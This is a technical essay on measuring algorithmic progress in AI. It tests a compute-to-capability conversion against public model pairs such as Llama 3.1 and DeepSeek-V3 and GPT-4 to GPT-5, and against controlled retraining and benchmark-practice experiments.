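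This exponent makes a large difference. With Cotra's value, a fourfold gain in labor would make total progress 1.5 times as fast, and a 12-fold gain would make it 2.3 times as fast. With the value implied by Anthropic's estimate, the same gains would make progress only 1.3 and 1.6 times as fast. The 12-fold speed-up that staff reported is therefore enough to explain a doubling only with Cotra's value. Self-reports are also weak evidence, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and their work has changed since they adopted it.

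Extra compute for experiments could make up for a shortfall in labor. In the square-root model, a developer with three times its usual experiment compute would need 2.7 times the labor, instead of 8 times, to reach the threshold. METR's published sentence is about training compute, which by the usual definition excludes experiments. An acceleration could therefore come from a larger research budget even if final training runs kept growing on trend.

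Anthropic has had the money to buy more compute. Todd estimates that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Steady tenfold growth wouldn't explain an acceleration by itself, because it was already under way before October 2025. Compute could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before or Anthropic used it more effectively.

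Hiring may also have contributed. METR's report quotes 11 researchers, and dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring. One ranked it as the top cause, and the other ranked it in the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

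## Checking the conversion against known training runs and controlled experiments

Outsiders can't check METR's redacted evidence, but they can test the conversion itself on models with public release dates and compute figures. With the average k and the trend in b that Ho and colleagues measured, a later model should outscore an earlier one by

ΔC = 0.168 ln(F₂/F₁) + 0.297t

where F₁ and F₂ are the training compute of the earlier and later models and t is the number of years between them. If the two models have the same score, ΔC is zero, and the later one should have needed about 6^t times less compute.

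A fair test needs compute figures that don't come from benchmark scores, which rules out entries such as Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A prediction could be wrong because the value of k is off, because the relationship isn't a straight line, or because one developer's methods are unusually good or bad. Comparisons that hold more factors fixed narrow down the cause.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What a failure would count against |
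|---|---|---|
| Two models with similar scores | Capability | One yearly rate for all developers |
| Successive flagship models | The developer | The sum of the compute and recipe terms |
| Old and new recipes, retrained at several sizes | Training text and tokenizer | A constant k, or a straight line |
| Old and new models after identical extra training | Practice at the task | Reading the residual as better algorithms |

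### Open models with similar scores

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two models do about equally well on MMLU, though DeepSeek-V3 used 11.5 times less compute. At a sixfold yearly rate, five months of progress should have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.1.

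Taken literally, an 11.5-fold saving in five months is about 300-fold a year. Even at the 60-fold annual rate in the title of Scher's analysis, the saving over that time would be only 5.7-fold. Treating the models as equal probably understates this gap, because DeepSeek-V3 does better on harder science and mathematics questions. At 11 ECI points per tenfold rise in compute, each point of DeepSeek-V3's lead would multiply the saving by 1.23.

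More likely, the two developers were never at the same level of efficiency. An 11.5-fold saving takes 16 months at the sixfold rate, so Meta would have been about 11 months behind DeepSeek when Meta released its flagship. One known cause is that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3.1 is not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from that design at about a factor of 2, based on other studies. That leaves a factor of 5.8, which is still nearly three times the prediction.

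This result shows that a model's release date isn't enough to determine its b. It doesn't refute the conversion, which lets every model have its own b.

Comparing two models from one developer removes some of the difference in methods. In Scher's Qwen example, the newer model needed about 11 times less compute than the older one, while the sixfold rate predicts a 3.1-fold saving over the seven and a half months between them. Longer thinking could account for the newer model's higher scores, but it can't explain the whole saving, because *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* also compares the two base models, before any reasoning training, and finds them very close in capability.

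These rates are less reliable when the models are close together in time. If the compute ratio between two models is wrong by a factor of 3, the implied yearly rate changes by a factor of 13 when the models are five months apart, but only by a factor of 1.25 when they are five years apart. Epoch AI has one comparison over the longer gap, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch converts the difference in scores into a yearly rate of 2-fold to 5-fold, using the slope of MMLU scores against compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. That is a little below sixfold, but it rests on one benchmark.

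Anyone choosing pairs after the fact will also tend to pick striking ones. Scher and Shah avoided this by making forecasts. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. They forecast the least compute that any model would need to score 65 by September 29, 2026.

| Forecast | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) |
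|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

This is a good design, but the intervals are too wide to settle much. A sixfold rate predicts 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is inside both intervals. Settling the forecasts also requires scores on the version of the index in use when the two made their forecasts, since Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

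### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the extra compute should have added 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, to the score. Nearly two years of average progress in methods should have added another 0.58, for a total of 0.97. The actual gain was 0.49, from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.09 for GPT-4.5. In effective compute, the predicted gain was a factor of about 320 and the actual gain was a factor of about 18.

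OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, marked as low precision, which would be about 3 times as much. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* instead estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the low figures give 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ones 4 × 10^26, so GPT-4.5 could have used about 4 to 20 times as much compute as GPT-4.

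| Compute ratio, GPT-4.5 to GPT-4 | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Part of the observed gain left for better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.49 | −0.01 |

The prediction would be correct only if GPT-4.5 had used about 40% less compute than GPT-4, which is implausible.

Using a different k doesn't improve the prediction either. Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 lowers the contribution from compute, but it comes with a faster trend in b, 0.40 units a year, and the prediction becomes 1.06. Llama 2's values give 0.97 and LLaMA's give 1.00. Because an error in k largely cancels out of the sum, this check can't test whether k is right. It is evidence against applying the average trend in b to this model.

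*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes a similar kind of forecast for GPT-4.5, assuming that methods become four times as efficient each year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a fourfold improvement in efficiency combined with ten times the compute would imply a gain of 0.84, which is still much too high.

The best explanation is that GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training, while the average trend includes models that had it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.51 above GPT-4o. If such training had added as much to GPT-4.5, its score would have been 2.60, close to the predicted 2.57. The slower trend from before April 2024 also fits. If training compute was growing fivefold a year during that period, b was rising by only about 0.08 units a year, which gives a predicted gain of 0.55. Both corrections are reasonable, but they are easier to find when the result is already known.

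For the next step, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the formula erred in the other direction and predicted too small a gain. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's final training run was smaller for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5, so the formula predicts a gain of at most 0.13, but the actual gain was 0.56. However, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

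From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the two errors nearly cancel. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would be 10^26 FLOP, or five times GPT-4's. (GPT-4.5 must then have used more than 10^26, so the figure of 6.4 × 10^25 is probably too low.) With five times the compute and 2.4 years of progress, the formula predicts a gain of 0.98, and the observed gain was 1.05. The formula estimates the average gain over two or three years fairly well but forecasts the next model poorly. Even the close match over the longer period is partly expected, because Ho and colleagues measured their trends on frontier models from the same period.

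### Recovering k without an anchor family

Two of the direct measurements by Ho and colleagues can be combined to check k without using any of Meta's slopes. The best score among models with about the same training compute rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, and the compute needed to reach about the same score fell by a median factor of ten a year.

The first number, 0.4, is the yearly rise in b. If the conversion is right, the second number, 10, equals exp(Δb/k), so k should be 0.4/ln 10, or about 0.17. This is close to the 0.168 from the anchor families.

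This is limited evidence. If the yearly fall in compute were 5-fold instead of 10-fold, k would be 0.25, and if it were 20-fold, 0.13. Estimates for individual groups of models varied much more than that. Still, the two measurements didn't imply a k several times too large or too small, as they easily could have.

### Retraining old designs

Released models differ in too many ways at once to show why b rises. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves, using the same web text and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They compared an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer in which they undid four changes developers had made since 2017. The changes were to the activation function, normalization, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule.

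A new design can look better just because researchers have tuned it more carefully. To limit this, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes. They then fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. A larger exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Design | Exponent | Growth in the modern transformer's compute multiplier over ten orders of magnitude |
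|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | none, by definition |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 2.8 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 7,600 times |

The last column follows from the ratio of the exponents. The conversion assumes that a change shifts the curve without altering its slope. The four newer changes and the choice between two common optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) shift the curve and barely change its slope. The switch from LSTM to transformer badly violates this assumption.

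This is fairly reassuring for scores since 2023, because Meta's anchor families are already modern transformers. Applying the k from those families to newer transformers doesn't require extrapolating across the break in slope that Gundlach and colleagues found. But their experiment measured loss in tiny models and didn't cover reinforcement learning, better data or mixture-of-experts designs, any of which could change the slope of a capability score.

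The results are evidence against treating the historical rate of progress as a function of time alone. An earlier observational study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the small experiments, the tested changes together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

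Extrapolating the curves to 2023 compute levels closes most of that gap:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between parameters and training text
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The total is 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the older estimate. By this calculation, a developer still working at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms over the period. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have produced a 32-fold hardware gain in ten years.

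The gain from better balance also depends on scale, although it doesn't come from a change in the exponent. Developers who followed the 2020 advice on model size would have drifted further from the best balance as their budgets grew. The penalty reaches about 46 at 10^25 FLOP under Gundlach and colleagues' formula. Nobody knows how many developers followed the advice.

The extrapolation is long for experiments that took three days on eight chips. The total is even more sensitive to the exponents if the curve's coefficient is held fixed instead of the loss at 10^16 FLOP. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% then gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million, although it also changes the losses that Gundlach and colleagues measured. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, gave a total of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The higher level of compute explains part of the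 difference, but the revision shows how easily such totals change. LSTMs may also have better settings that nobody has found, because few researchers have tried to scale them.

### Separating data from model design

Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset throughout, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the model recipe and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of training text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models from scratch using combinations of these recipes and datasets, at compute budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

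At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest. The newest model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year (error range 1.49 to 1.65).

On a logarithmic scale, 1.57-fold is only a quarter of the sixfold residual. The sixfold figure could still be right, because the experiment left out post-training, distillation, text written by other models, and any gain that appears only in large runs. But the result makes it hard to attribute the whole residual to better model design, which contributed only 1.24-fold a year in the experiment.

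The joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years, about a third of the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. That fraction is close to the 37% in the transformer experiments. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But even if the effects on scores roughly add, the compute multipliers may not multiply, especially if the curve of score against log compute bends.

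Some of the year-by-year results are odd. The Pile, a large and varied dataset from after 2019, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, court opinions and code don't help with everyday multiple-choice questions. The Pile might do better than OpenWebText on a coding benchmark. Patel and Han also warn that their error ranges understate the uncertainty about model recipes, since they could do only limited tuning on each one.

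They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, the 12-fold gain would shrink at the frontier. For further work, they mainly suggest repeating the experiment with bigger runs. Those runs would be close to an ideal anchor family, since outsiders would know the data, recipe and compute at every size. Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo-2, already publishes a ladder of small models with its recipe.

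### Giving every model the same practice

Newer training text may help partly because it resembles the tests. A developer can legitimately include many multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems in the training data, and a model that has practiced the format will score higher. This is different from cheating by training on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated the effect of such practice from other improvements.

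One study split 56 base models with known training compute, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. An analyst using the usual method would attribute these gains to algorithmic quality. In the LLaMA family, GSM8K scores rose by about 15 points per e-fold increase in compute, so a 19-point gain would count as a compute multiplier of about 3.5.

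Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterward, the two groups' scores had no statistically significant difference at equal compute.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had practiced more. In the first, giving the extra training only to older models recreated a gap of about the same size. The second changed the question format. Newer models had no advantage on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, under the standard method, which takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. They did have one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.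 Dropping that format on MMLU itself removed the newer models' advantage, so they were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't clearly know more.

The adjustment reduced the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute to a sixth of its original size. This is the most direct evidence against attributing the residual to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect by comparing benchmarks that developers report with those they don't, but practice at a common format would raise scores on both.

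The same experiment is encouraging for k and the straight line. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked much better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After it, all three families followed very similar trends against compute. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the adjustment and 95% after it. A family's slope on unadjusted scores may therefore partly measure how much practice its models had, which could be one reason Meta's three families give different values of k.

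However, methods may have improved even when newer models score the same as older ones at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that newer models tend to be small and heavily overtrained, and give the example of Llama 3 8B, which closely matches Llama 2 70B with similar compute. According to the loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of Llama 3 8B's size trained on 15 trillion tokens should only match an optimally trained model with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a sixth of Llama 2 70B's compute. Meta must have made up the difference with better data or methods in nine months. The calculation goes far beyond the range of the formula's data, so the size of that gain is a rough guess, but there was some real progress despite the similar scores.

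The findings also held on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and the most difficult MATH problems, and for 36 models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. All of these models predate the reasoning models behind the recent rise in scores. Repeating the test on today's frontier models would be difficult because it requires access to their parameters and a large supply of practice material for each task. If a developer has built a private collection of practice tasks, outsiders have no equivalent on which to train the other models.
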